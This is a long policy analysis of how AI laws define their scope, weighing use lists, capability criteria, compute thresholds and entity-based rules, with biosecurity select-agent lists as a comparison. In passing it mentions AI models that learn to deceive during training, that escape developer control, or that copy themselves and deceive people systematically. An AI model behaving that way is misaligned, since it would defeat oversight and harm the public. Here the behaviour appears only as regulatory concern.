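# Enumerated harm lists versus capability-based criteria for governing general-purpose AI

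## Two ways to define what an AI rule covers

The material scope of a law on artificial intelligence is what the law applies to, as distinct from whom, where and when it governs. Drafters of AI rules have mainly used two techniques to define it. An *enumerated list* names the items covered, such as uses of AI like scoring exams or sorting job applications or, in other fields of law, organisms and products. A *capability criterion* covers models based on what they are able to do, regardless of how they are used. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Its rules for AI systems rely largely on lists of uses.

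*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for regulating only models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", meaning those that could cause harm so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient. It also raised the option of defining scope by how a developer builds a model, since capabilities are a feature of the finished product. Perault (2025) argued for regulating use instead in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the answer because it invests in AI companies. Perault pointed out that no single law governs how firms build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it.

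### One harm, two rules

Suppose someone makes a biological weapon with the help of an AI model. Two invented rules could address this:

> *Use ban.* No person may use an AI system to develop, produce or acquire a biological weapon.

> *Capability duty.* Before releasing an AI model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, its developer must assess that ability, put safeguards in place and report both to the regulator.

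The use ban applies to the person using the AI and closely resembles existing American criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets a penalty of up to life imprisonment for anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon". A prosecutor therefore has to prove an act, the defendant's knowledge and a hostile purpose. The statute also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, so the police can intervene before anyone is hurt, but only after someone has begun. A person who worked with a chatbot commits the same crime as one who worked from library books. The statute also punishes those who *knowingly* help a foreign state or an organisation to get such a weapon, but a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people ordinarily doesn't know that it is giving such help.

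The capability duty binds the developer before release, when nobody has yet misused the model. The regulator therefore has to show what the model can do, rather than what anyone intended. That has to be measured, and a finding of "expert-level" ability depends on which experts the model is compared with, how much effort testers put into drawing the ability out, and how far the model goes beyond what a search engine would have found.

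California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, has wording close to this. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the online archive AGORA, lists a model's "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon as one of its "catastrophic risks" if the foreseeable result is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of such risks by the day they release the model. But the statute applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, without requiring the state to prove a capability, and it leaves large developers to define the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous.

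Outside the United States and China, governments have mostly banned uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 127 prohibitions bearing on general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. About half of the use prohibitions are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues note that an evaluator can test a capability before release, whereas regulators can enforce a use ban only after misconduct occurs. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but this understates the law's reach because the count excludes national security instruments and ordinary criminal statutes that don't mention AI.

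### Why general-purpose models make the choice hard

For a model built to do one task, the two techniques cover nearly the same things. *General-purpose AI models*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that identifies faulty components on a production line. A rule that names that use covers nearly everything the model can do. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data without a specific task in mind. The same model can draft a tenancy letter, tutor a biology student and work out why a cell culture keeps dying. Help with the cell culture is *dual-use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications, and the model's answer may be the same, word for word, for both.

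Product law usually handles varied uses through the *intended purpose*, the use for which a provider says a product is meant. *Article 3* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, ties this purpose to the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The maker of a general-purpose model can truthfully write "assistant for everyday tasks" in these documents, but its customers, and their customers, decide how the model is used. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which widens the scope somewhat but still depends on a stated purpose from which the use departs.

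Legislators are no better placed than the developer to choose which uses a rule should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers, many of them generalists, will struggle to foresee how people will use models that may make new kinds of activity possible. They add that some dangers come from the model itself rather than from a particular use. For example, a model may learn to deceive during training, and the person using it has little ability to notice. On these points, the case for basing a rule's coverage on the model is strong.

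Capability is not necessarily the right basis for a statute, because a model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm, and most people who could misuse it never will. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize capability triggers almost as strongly as use rules. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and those properties are hardest to identify during training. A law that applied only after a developer found a dangerous property would also give developers a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead, for instance any that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research and development. The regulator would avoid some difficult measurements at the outset, but whoever writes the companies' duties would still have to decide which uses or capabilities those duties cover.

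### The designs in between

Few real rules use only one of these approaches. The table gives six versions of the biological-weapons rule, all with invented wording, and shows how each would apply to a case its drafters did not foresee.

| Design | Sample wording | A case nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive list | "The following uses are prohibited: (a) designing a pathogen; (b) producing a toxin." | Outside the rule until the legislature amends it |
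| Illustrative list | "Uses that endanger public health, such as designing a pathogen, are prohibited." | Inside, if a court finds that it fits the general words |
| List of capabilities | "This law applies to models able to (a) design a pathogen or (b) guide a novice in growing one." | Inside if the model has a listed ability, even where the use is new |
| Function criterion | "This law applies to any work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, whatever the organism or method." | Inside, if it has the stated effect |
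| Proxy threshold | "This law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations." | Inside or outside according to the number alone |
| Catch-all clause | "No one may supply any other AI service knowing that the customer seeks a biological weapon." | Inside, if the regulator can prove what the supplier knew |

A *function criterion* sets a rule's scope by what an item does or an activity brings about, rather than by name or origin. It is closely related to the capability criterion, but it can cover experiments and strands of DNA as well as models. Regulators of dangerous biology have been moving from lists of organisms towards function criteria.

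A *proxy threshold* is a measurable number that stands in for a capability that is harder to measure. For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it misses capability that comes from other sources. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing compute thresholds all still count training, and that none imposes a duty based on the computing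 power a model uses while answering.

Other ways of setting a threshold also have problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a moving threshold that covers any general-purpose system whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. It acknowledges that very few systems would be in scope if benchmark scores improved more slowly. The EU uses a numerical threshold, but the European Commission can also designate individual models that fall below it. The Commission explains that such models can still pose systemic risk, for example through their reach or the software around them.

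A *catch-all clause* covers unlisted items because of their purpose, their end use or what the supplier knows. The American weapons statute has a similar provision. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it is a crime, separate from the main offence, to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in an amount that cannot reasonably be explained by protection, legitimate research or another peaceful use. The offence carries up to ten years in prison and does not depend on a list of organisms.

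### Lists inside capability rules

Many capability rules contain lists, so the two approaches overlap. California's statute, for example, defines catastrophic risk with a closed list of three entries: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model, step by step, through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. On the wording in AGORA's copy, this seems to fall outside the definition, because the attack involves none of the listed weapons, the gang supervises the model throughout, and the model never escapes anyone's control.

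The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the Act, would treat the hospital case differently. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The attack is a cyber offence, with or without a supervisor. Developers must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a danger missing from the list can still be covered, but this depends first on the developer's willingness to find it.

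Lists of uses vary in the same way. The EU's list of banned practices is exhaustive, so when "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of people without their consent, became widespread, legislators had to amend the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* now shows nine prohibited practices, up from eight. Comparing "lists" with "capabilities" can therefore mislead, and it is more informative to ask what a rule lists (uses, abilities, harms, organisms) and how it treats cases not on the list.

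### Coverage, evasion, administrability

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew on European and American law to derive six requirements for a legal definition. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Three broader tests cover most of these requirements and also account for people trying to get around the rule, which Schuett's list does not.

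*Coverage* is how well a rule's scope matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule whose scope is too narrow suffers from *under-inclusion*. For example, a statute that bans the use of AI "to design or produce a pathogen" would not apply to a man who asks a model how best to release a vial stolen from a laboratory in a railway station, because he has designed and produced nothing. A statute that places heavy duties on every model "able to predict how a mutation changes a virus" would have the opposite problem, *over-inclusion*, because it would apply to a hospital's tool for choosing antiviral drugs.

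*Evasion* means changing the form of an activity to escape a rule's scope without changing the harm. Suppose a law requires a licence to sell AI services "intended for pathogen design". A company could evade it by renaming its service "protein engineering for vaccine research" and rewriting the brochure, without changing the software. Companies can also evade numerical thresholds. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. Evasion requires a motive, whereas a gap in coverage can arise without one. OpenAI, for example, presumably built o1-mini to be cheap and good at mathematics, not to stay below a threshold in a California bill.

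*Administrability* is whether regulators and regulated parties can apply a rule predictably and at tolerable cost. Suppose a law covers any model that gives "significant help" with a biological weapon. A developer tests its model with a multiple-choice exam and reports no significant help. The regulator's contractor spends four months watching novices use the model in a laboratory and reports that it did help significantly. The law does not specify which test counts, and by the time a court decides, the developer has released two more models. California's statute partly addresses this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

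Schuett also scored different kinds of definition against the six requirements. Definitions by application and by capability both did well on precision and practicability but failed on under-inclusion. Capability definitions also failed on over-inclusion, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but the vending machine poses little danger. They did better than application definitions on flexibility, since new applications will almost certainly keep appearing. Their good score for precision is somewhat doubtful today, because it rested on abilities that a machine either has or lacks, such as handling physical objects, while "expert-level assistance" is a matter of degree.

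Different kinds of evidence bear on different tests. Legal theory can explain why and under what conditions a design should fail, but it supplies no failure rates. Biosecurity and export control offer decades of experience with real evaders and a record of how governments amended their rules in response. The analogy to AI is limited, because a customs officer can handle a chip or a vial but not a model. AI law in operation is the most direct evidence on administrability, since companies and regulators now have to work out who is covered. It offers little evidence on harm yet, because the EU's rules for its main list of high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Controlled tests are the only source of error rates for coverage and evasion. A researcher who knows the right answers beforehand can count the misses and false alarms, then disguise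 the harmful cases and count again. However, the cases are artificial, and the participants do not face fines, lawyers or deadlines.

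## What legal theory predicts about lists and general criteria

Legal theorists have argued for half a century about a closely related choice, between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes in advance what the law requires, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves part of what the law requires to be decided when someone applies it to a particular act. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

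Enumerated lists are usually closer to rules, and capability criteria to standards, but there are exceptions. A list could include a ban on "manipulative uses of AI", which leaves nearly everything to the judge. And a clerk could apply a capability criterion that covers every model scoring above 80% on a named virology exam. Predictions about rules therefore hold for a list only if its entries are precise, and predictions about standards hold for a capability criterion only if the drafters do not specify how to measure the capability.

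### Why precise rules misfire

Every rule rests on a generalization. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners, but the ban also keeps out a calm guide dog and does nothing about a man with a noisy parrot. DeCew, reviewing a book by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, reports his view that such over- and under-inclusion raise the question of whether to revise a rule but don't make it defective. Meanwhile the rule is often entrenched, meaning it controls decisions even where the generalization fails. One example is a drinking age of 21, which is under-inclusive because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly. If bartenders judged each customer's maturity instead, the law would depend on the bartender.

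Administrative lawyers divide a rule's precision into three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words mean the same thing to everyone, *accessible* if people can apply it easily, and *congruent* if following it produces the result lawmakers wanted. These qualities often conflict. For decades, American regulators barred airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. This rule was transparent and accessible, but it grounded many healthy pilots. A ban on flying "while posing an unreasonable risk" would be more congruent, but two doctors might disagree about what it meant. A long table of ages, blood pressures and scan results could be both transparent and fairly congruent, but few pilots could apply it to themselves. Among AI rules, a compute threshold resembles the age limit, "expert-level assistance" resembles the ban on unreasonable risk, and a detailed testing protocol resembles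 the medical table.

Kaplow separates how complex a law is from when it gets its content. Critics often call rules crude when they really object that a particular rule is too simple. A complex rule can be more accurate than a standard that a busy official applies by looking at two facts. Kaplow (1997) also noted in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, that people devise schemes to get around simple commands, so extra detail can reduce both evasion and its costs. A short list of AI uses may therefore fail because it is short, and a longer one might do better.

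### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner weighed the costs of making laws more precise against the benefits. A more detailed law costs more to write and goes out of date sooner, but it makes disputes less expensive to settle. Kaplow built on this by comparing rules with standards, a comparison that depends heavily on how often the law will apply. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem beforehand, while a standard usually costs more to use, because everyone who consults it has to repeat some of that investigation.

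Let *W* be the cost of writing the law, *a* the cost of applying it to one case, and *n* the number of cases. Ignoring mistakes for now, the rule is cheaper when:

> *n* > (*W* of the rule − *W* of the standard) ÷ (*a* of the standard − *a* of the rule)

Suppose a regulator wants to decide which AI models need special safeguards. A detailed rule costs $20 million to write, because someone has to find out which tests predict harm, while a one-sentence standard costs $2 million. Applying the rule to a developer's model costs $10,000. Applying the standard costs $310,000, because both sides hire experts. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 60 cases. Now suppose a separate law governs how the public uses AI, and that writing it as a rule or a standard costs the same as before. A user spends $1 worth of time checking the rule, or $20 worth working out what the standard requires.

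| Invented figures | Detailed rule | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $20 million | $2 million |
| Applying it to one developer | $10,000 | $310,000 |
| Total for 12 developers, one case each | $20.12 million | $5.72 million |
| Applying it to one user | $1 | $20 |
| Total for 5 million users, one case each | $25 million | $102 million |

On these figures, the standard is much cheaper than the rule for a dozen developers but much more expensive for the public. A legislature could reasonably put a general duty on the developers and give everyone else a short, precise list of prohibited acts.

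A detailed rule can be cheaper even with few developers, because the formula depends on the number of decisions. If each of the 12 companies needs more than five decisions before the rule goes out of date, the total passes 60 and the detailed rule is cheaper. A company that releases a new model every two months would pass five decisions within a year. Fast technical change weakens the case for a detailed rule, since a rule that lasts six months has only six months to recover its cost.

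The $102 million is also somewhat misleading, because most users would guess rather than spend $20 worth of time on the question. Kaplow's second main point is that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A teacher unsure whether AI-assisted marking is "high-risk" may give up a harmless use, while a less careful colleague continues a harmful one.

Texas's proposed House Bill 1709 shows what can go wrong when a vague test applies to many people. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill named fields such as banking, insurance and employment, and required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI made decisions with a "material impact" on access to them. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement,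 or to draft the job description with a language model. Legislators seriously considered the bill until mid-March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan present it as evidence against regulating uses, but it is better evidence against vague wording. A bill limited to software that makes the final choice between applicants would also have regulated a use, and most employers would have known whether it applied to them.

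### Principles now, rules later

Specific rules become easier to write as regulators learn more. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, while regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply. Meanwhile, it says, governments should urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge grows, more of the requirements should become specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. The right level of detail can differ from one requirement to another.

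A regulator who doesn't yet know which tests predict harm would pay $20 million for a rule that is probably wrong. Decisions made under a principle produce examples that make the later rule cheaper to write.

Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind the proposal, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. If a company knows far more than its regulator and would prefer to do less, it has a good deal of influence over what a vague principle means. It can say, for example, that another month of testing would be ruinously expensive, and the regulator may be unable to check.

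Their answer also depends on regulators being better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible for bad practices. An inspector doesn't need to know the ideal length of a biosecurity test to see that two afternoons without a biologist were inadequate. It is less convincing when the company has a competent team and a 200-page report. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. There is also no guarantee in the sequence that the rules will follow, and companies that have grown comfortable with a principle may lobby to keep it.

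The proposal mostly concerns what developers must do rather than which developers are covered. A company can work with a broad duty and discuss it with the regulator, but it first needs to know whether the duty applies to it. Legal theory therefore allows a precise test for coverage alongside general obligations for the companies covered.

### Knives, and uses nobody can list

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife. Some of these knives combine more than 30 tools, and their makers can't foresee every use. AI has far more uses. They cite one study that sorted the uses of large language models into at least a hundred categories, and another that found more than 1,300 non-military uses of AI in the US federal government as of 2023. They conclude that prescriptive, one-size-fits-all rules won't work. They also doubt that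 performance standards or after-the-fact liability would work well, because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them. They favour *management-based regulation*, which requires firms to identify and manage their own risks.

The comparison supports lists more than this conclusion suggests. No legislature has tried to list every use of a knife. Governments punish stabbing, restrict switchblades and butterfly knives, and leave ordinary uses such as opening letters unregulated. A list of forbidden uses needs to contain only the harmful ones, and many of those are old crimes that people can now commit with new tools. Being unable to list every use is a serious problem only when a law tries to sort all uses by risk, or when the harmful uses are themselves new.

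Airports treat knives differently, with a rule closer to a capability criterion. Staff keep virtually all knives out of the passenger cabin, whatever the owner intends, because one attack could kill everyone on board and a passenger loses little by packing the knife in the hold. The case for a capability criterion for AI is likewise strongest when the potential harm is extreme and the restriction burdens users little. The second condition is harder to meet with AI, since restricting a general model can affect all its users at once.

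Management-based regulation also requires someone to define which risks are covered. Unless the law lists them, firms told to manage "their risks" decide for themselves which risks count.

### When practical barriers fall

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, generally prefer rules on applications and consequences to rules on models. The same model raises questions about suitable content when it writes children's stories, about confidentiality when a lawyer uses it, and about security when a programmer does. These applications have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as size and training compute, which predict none of the harms well. Rules on the model therefore tend to cover many applications but address each only superficially.

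They illustrate the risk of evasion with the EU's law on genetically modified crops. By their account, the law targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The new crops had commercially useful traits similar to those the producers had wanted before, and may be at least as risky. The example is strong evidence against defining coverage by *technique*, but much weaker evidence against a capability or function criterion, since a law covering any crop with a specified new trait would have applied to crops made by either method.

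Wang and colleagues also give one of the better reasons not to rely on use bans alone. Existing law often works because the forbidden act is difficult. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs training, materials, equipment and time, and regulators have built controls around those needs. AI could weaken these controls by combining several steps into one, finding routes that use uncontrolled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper. More people would then be able to break the same criminal statute. As an invented example, suppose a ban deters 99% of those who have both the wish and the ability to make a weapon. If AI increases their number from 100 to 10,000, the number who go ahead rises from one to 100.

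That argument supports earlier intervention, but not necessarily at the model. Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers probably remain even if AI spreads the knowledge, so controls on biological materials and laboratories may still stop most attempts. They mostly oppose model-level rules and would allow rules based on technical properties only under three conditions: rules on uses and consequences are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They name catastrophic harm, including AI-assisted bioweapons, as a reason for such rules, and this is also the case where a capability criterion is most attractive.

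### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan call their proposal to regulate the biggest-spending developers *entity-based regulation*. Their sample wording covers companies that spent more than $1 billion in the previous year or plan to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where American regulators supervise many institutions as a whole because products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve products one by one because a pill changes little after it is made.

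Some dangers come from the company rather than from a model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for accidents, and no rule about a model's properties would address either. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with both a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it.

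This approach also removes the need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a report for each new model, lawyers will argue about which adjustment made it new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities it has found, and file an additional report whenever it makes a decision likely to increase them substantially.

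A company might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. By their count, only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt would probably be obvious. This is a good answer, and a stronger one than any available for a rule about intended purpose, because a company can change a product's stated purpose by editing its marketing material.

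The weak point of a $1 billion spending threshold is that it may not cover a model well behind the frontier that can help a novice make a weapon, because the developer may spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime if only a few firms make such models. If many firms do, Ball and Ramakrishnan consider restrictions on use and possession, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending on defences for critical infrastructure.

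The proposal also depends on judging capability. The sample wording counts only research meant to produce models with broad abilities, including reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". If a carmaker spends $1.3 billion on driving software, part of which can hold a conversation and plan a holiday, an accountant can verify the total, but somebody still has to decide how much of it went toward a model with broad abilities. That question is narrower than whether a model is dangerous, and it concerns few companies, so entity-based regulation is relatively easy to administer.

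### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners want to prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post by a corporate lawyer on the forum LessWrong, objects that such a law couldn't apply until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The lawyer would instead prohibit *precursor capabilities*, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically. Developers would be liable if their AI reached the capability threshold, whatever they intended.

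The objection is slightly too strong. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and courts punish dangerous driving without waiting for a crash. But they know which driving is dangerous because they have seen thousands of crashes. An extinction standard has no earlier cases, and the first clear one would come too late for anyone to learn from it. Kaplow's comparison also suggests that deciding after the act what a law requires is tolerable when mistakes are small and frequent, but very bad when the first mistake may be irreversible.

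The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. International inspectors use these figures to plan their checks, not as treaty limits, but they still show how a measurable precursor helps enforcement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no agreed way to measure systematic deception by an AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize capability triggers for this reason, yet even they would consider a cautiously drafted one for models that *clearly* show a highly dangerous capability.

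A law can also be precise about the wrong things. One commenter on the post pointed to the former US ban on "assault weapons", which listed models and features. In the commenter's view, many of the features were cosmetic, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI precursors could easily repeat this drafting problem by naming what is easy to observe. The same commenter would publish a long list of forbidden methods and also forbid any new route to the same result. This catch-all clause brings back some of the vagueness that the lawyer wanted to remove. Another commenter would start with a deliberately broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves. This makes sense if one missed system could be fatal, but it would at first restrict harmless projects, whose developers would have good reason to oppose the law.

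### Fair notice

The best argument for lists is that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand, and European law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Vague laws also give officials room to pursue companies they dislike and ignore the rest.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has long favoured precision. It recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission state its legal interpretations and standards on registration as rules, as far as feasible, rather than leave them in its answers to individual companies. It made similar recommendations about immigration, parole and banking. A company with no lawyer in Washington can read a published rule but is less likely to know what officials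 told a competitor.

Capability criteria have an additional notice problem. A person deciding whether to make a fake sexual image knows what the image will be, but a developer starting to train a model doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do, and may find out only after paying for the training. If the law penalizes training a model with a forbidden capability, the developer could break it without having had any way to know. A duty that begins when the developer discovers the capability is fairer, but it gives developers a reason not to look for it. A duty to test every large model, with further obligations depending on the results, avoids most of both problems, though it needs a simple trigger, such as spending or training compute, to identify which models to test.

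Fair notice is less of an obstacle for the largest developers. Schuett and colleagues assume that these companies can handle regulatory uncertainty, and a firm spending over $1 billion a year on research can pay lawyers and ask the regulator for guidance. The assumption doesn't extend to a university laboratory or a nine-person start-up. It is also weaker when a violation can lead to prison than when the law only requires a developer to publish a report.

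Lists have this advantage only when their entries are clear, and the Texas bill's were not. But a precise list also makes gaps easier to find and exploit. The lawyer on LessWrong compares this to tax avoidance, where large companies follow the letter of the law and still avoid most of the tax it was meant to collect. To manage both risks, lawmakers can use precise lists for crimes and broader criteria for duties to test, report and correct, where regulators can tell a company that misjudges its obligations to fix the problem before penalizing it.

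### How large the errors are

The cost comparison above left out mistakes, and including them can reverse its results. On the invented figures, a list for 5 million users cost $77 million less than a standard. If each harmful use missing from the list does $2 million of damage, and the standard would have caught them all, the list becomes more expensive at 39 missed cases. It is still the better choice if it misses one user in 200,000, or 25 cases, but not if it misses one in 100,000, or 50 cases. The standard would miss some cases too, and officials might apply it badly.

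For the dozen developers, the standard saved $14.4 million. A small change in the chance of a $1 billion disaster, about the level at which California's definition of catastrophic risk begins, could outweigh that saving. If the detailed rule reduced the chance by 1.5 percentage points, it would prevent an expected $15 million in losses and be the cheaper design. If it instead increased the chance by the same amount, because developers trained their models to pass the named tests, the standard's advantage would roughly double to $29.4 million.

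Theory can identify these quantities but can't estimate them. Whether a list misses one harmful user in 100,000 or one in 200,000 depends on how inventive people are, how often legislators amend the list and how well investigators recognise a disguised use. Whether a capability test lets a dangerous model through depends on who runs it and how thoroughly they test the model.

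## How rules on dangerous biology moved away from lists of organisms

American regulators have used a list to control the most dangerous pathogens and toxins since the 1990s, so there is a long record of how such a rule performs. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who possesses, uses or transfers the listed pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) studied the programme as a possible model for AI regulation in *Catching bugs*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

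### How the Select Agent Program works

The list has more than 80 entries. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten farming. A laboratory must register for each agent it wants to keep. The FBI runs background checks, and inspectors visit before the work can begin. The laboratory must also write plans to prevent theft, protect its workers and respond to emergencies. Registration lasts three years, and inspectors return at least once during that time, often unannounced. If regulators revoke a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop all work with the agents concerned.

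From 2003 through 2016, regulators suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 institutions. About 300 were registered in 2016. If the number was similar in earlier years, about one in 420 registered institutions was sanctioned each year. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this rate fairly high and take it as a sign that the programme has made the country safer. Inspectors did find violations serious enough to act on, but nobody knows how many thefts or infections they prevented. The three former CDC officials interviewed for the report all called registration effective, though they were hardly neutral. One of them, who now works at a high-containment laboratory, had a colleague who faced a year's wait to register.

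Most laboratories can easily tell whether the programme applies to them, because they only need to check whether they hold a listed organism such as plague bacteria. A scientist who studies the common cold can ignore the rules. In a 2009 survey of American biodefence researchers, 41% preferred the programme's clear requirements to the more flexible advice in the standard laboratory safety handbook. Anderson-Samways and Acharya caution that they could not find out what the other 59% thought. The handbook is also only advisory, so researchers may have disliked having to interpret it alone.

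The programme also restricts a few types of experiment with listed agents, such as making one resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. Between January 2014 and December 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might need permission. Only 20 met the definition, and regulators refused eight of those, which probably stopped some risky work. Researchers probably submitted many of the other 93 because they couldn't tell whether a rule about what an experiment does applied to them, or because they wanted to make sure.

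Some laboratories have tried to look safer than they are. In a study of about 2,250 violations, unannounced inspections turned up more high-risk ones than scheduled visits did. Two of the former officials said that laboratories clean up, and may fudge data, when they know inspectors are coming. These tactics evade the safety requirements but not the list, because a laboratory that holds anthrax has to register however safe it looks.

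### Organisms the list missed

Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* that lists of species are both too specific and too ambiguous for many of their current uses. Such lists depend on an organism's name being a good guide to what it can do, and genetic engineering has weakened that link.

A list can also fail when a dangerous strain emerges in nature. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are of little concern, but in 2010 researchers described one that had caused anthrax in chimpanzees. It carried two loops of DNA similar to those that make the anthrax bacterium deadly. American regulators did not add this strain to the select agent list until 2016, and Millett and colleagues report that many other control lists still omitted it in 2023. The delay is striking because the strain closely resembled the bacterium used in the 2001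 letter attacks. A rule covering any bacterium that forms spores and causes anthrax-like disease would have applied to the strain as soon as it was discovered.

For influenza A, the select agent list names only the reconstructed 1918 virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. It omits H2N2, which caused the pandemic of 1957. An entry for all "influenza A viruses" would close this gap, but it would also cover mild strains. Millett and colleagues write that research to make H2N2 more transmissible would not require enhanced federal oversight. That is true under the select agent rules, but a separate 2017 policy on enhanced pandemic pathogens arguably covered such work if it was government-funded.

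Some viruses have no clear place on any list of species. Researchers often join fragments of different viruses to make vaccines, gene therapies and cancer treatments. A hybrid of viruses from different families may fall outside the programme even if it contains genes from a select agent. The list alone doesn't settle whether the programme covers certain hybrids within one family, and official guidance calls for "careful review" of them. Judging a hybrid by what it does can also be hard. Millett and colleagues cite a laboratory worker who caught HIV during routine experiments with supposedly non-infectious viruses, possibly because a hybrid had formed by accident.

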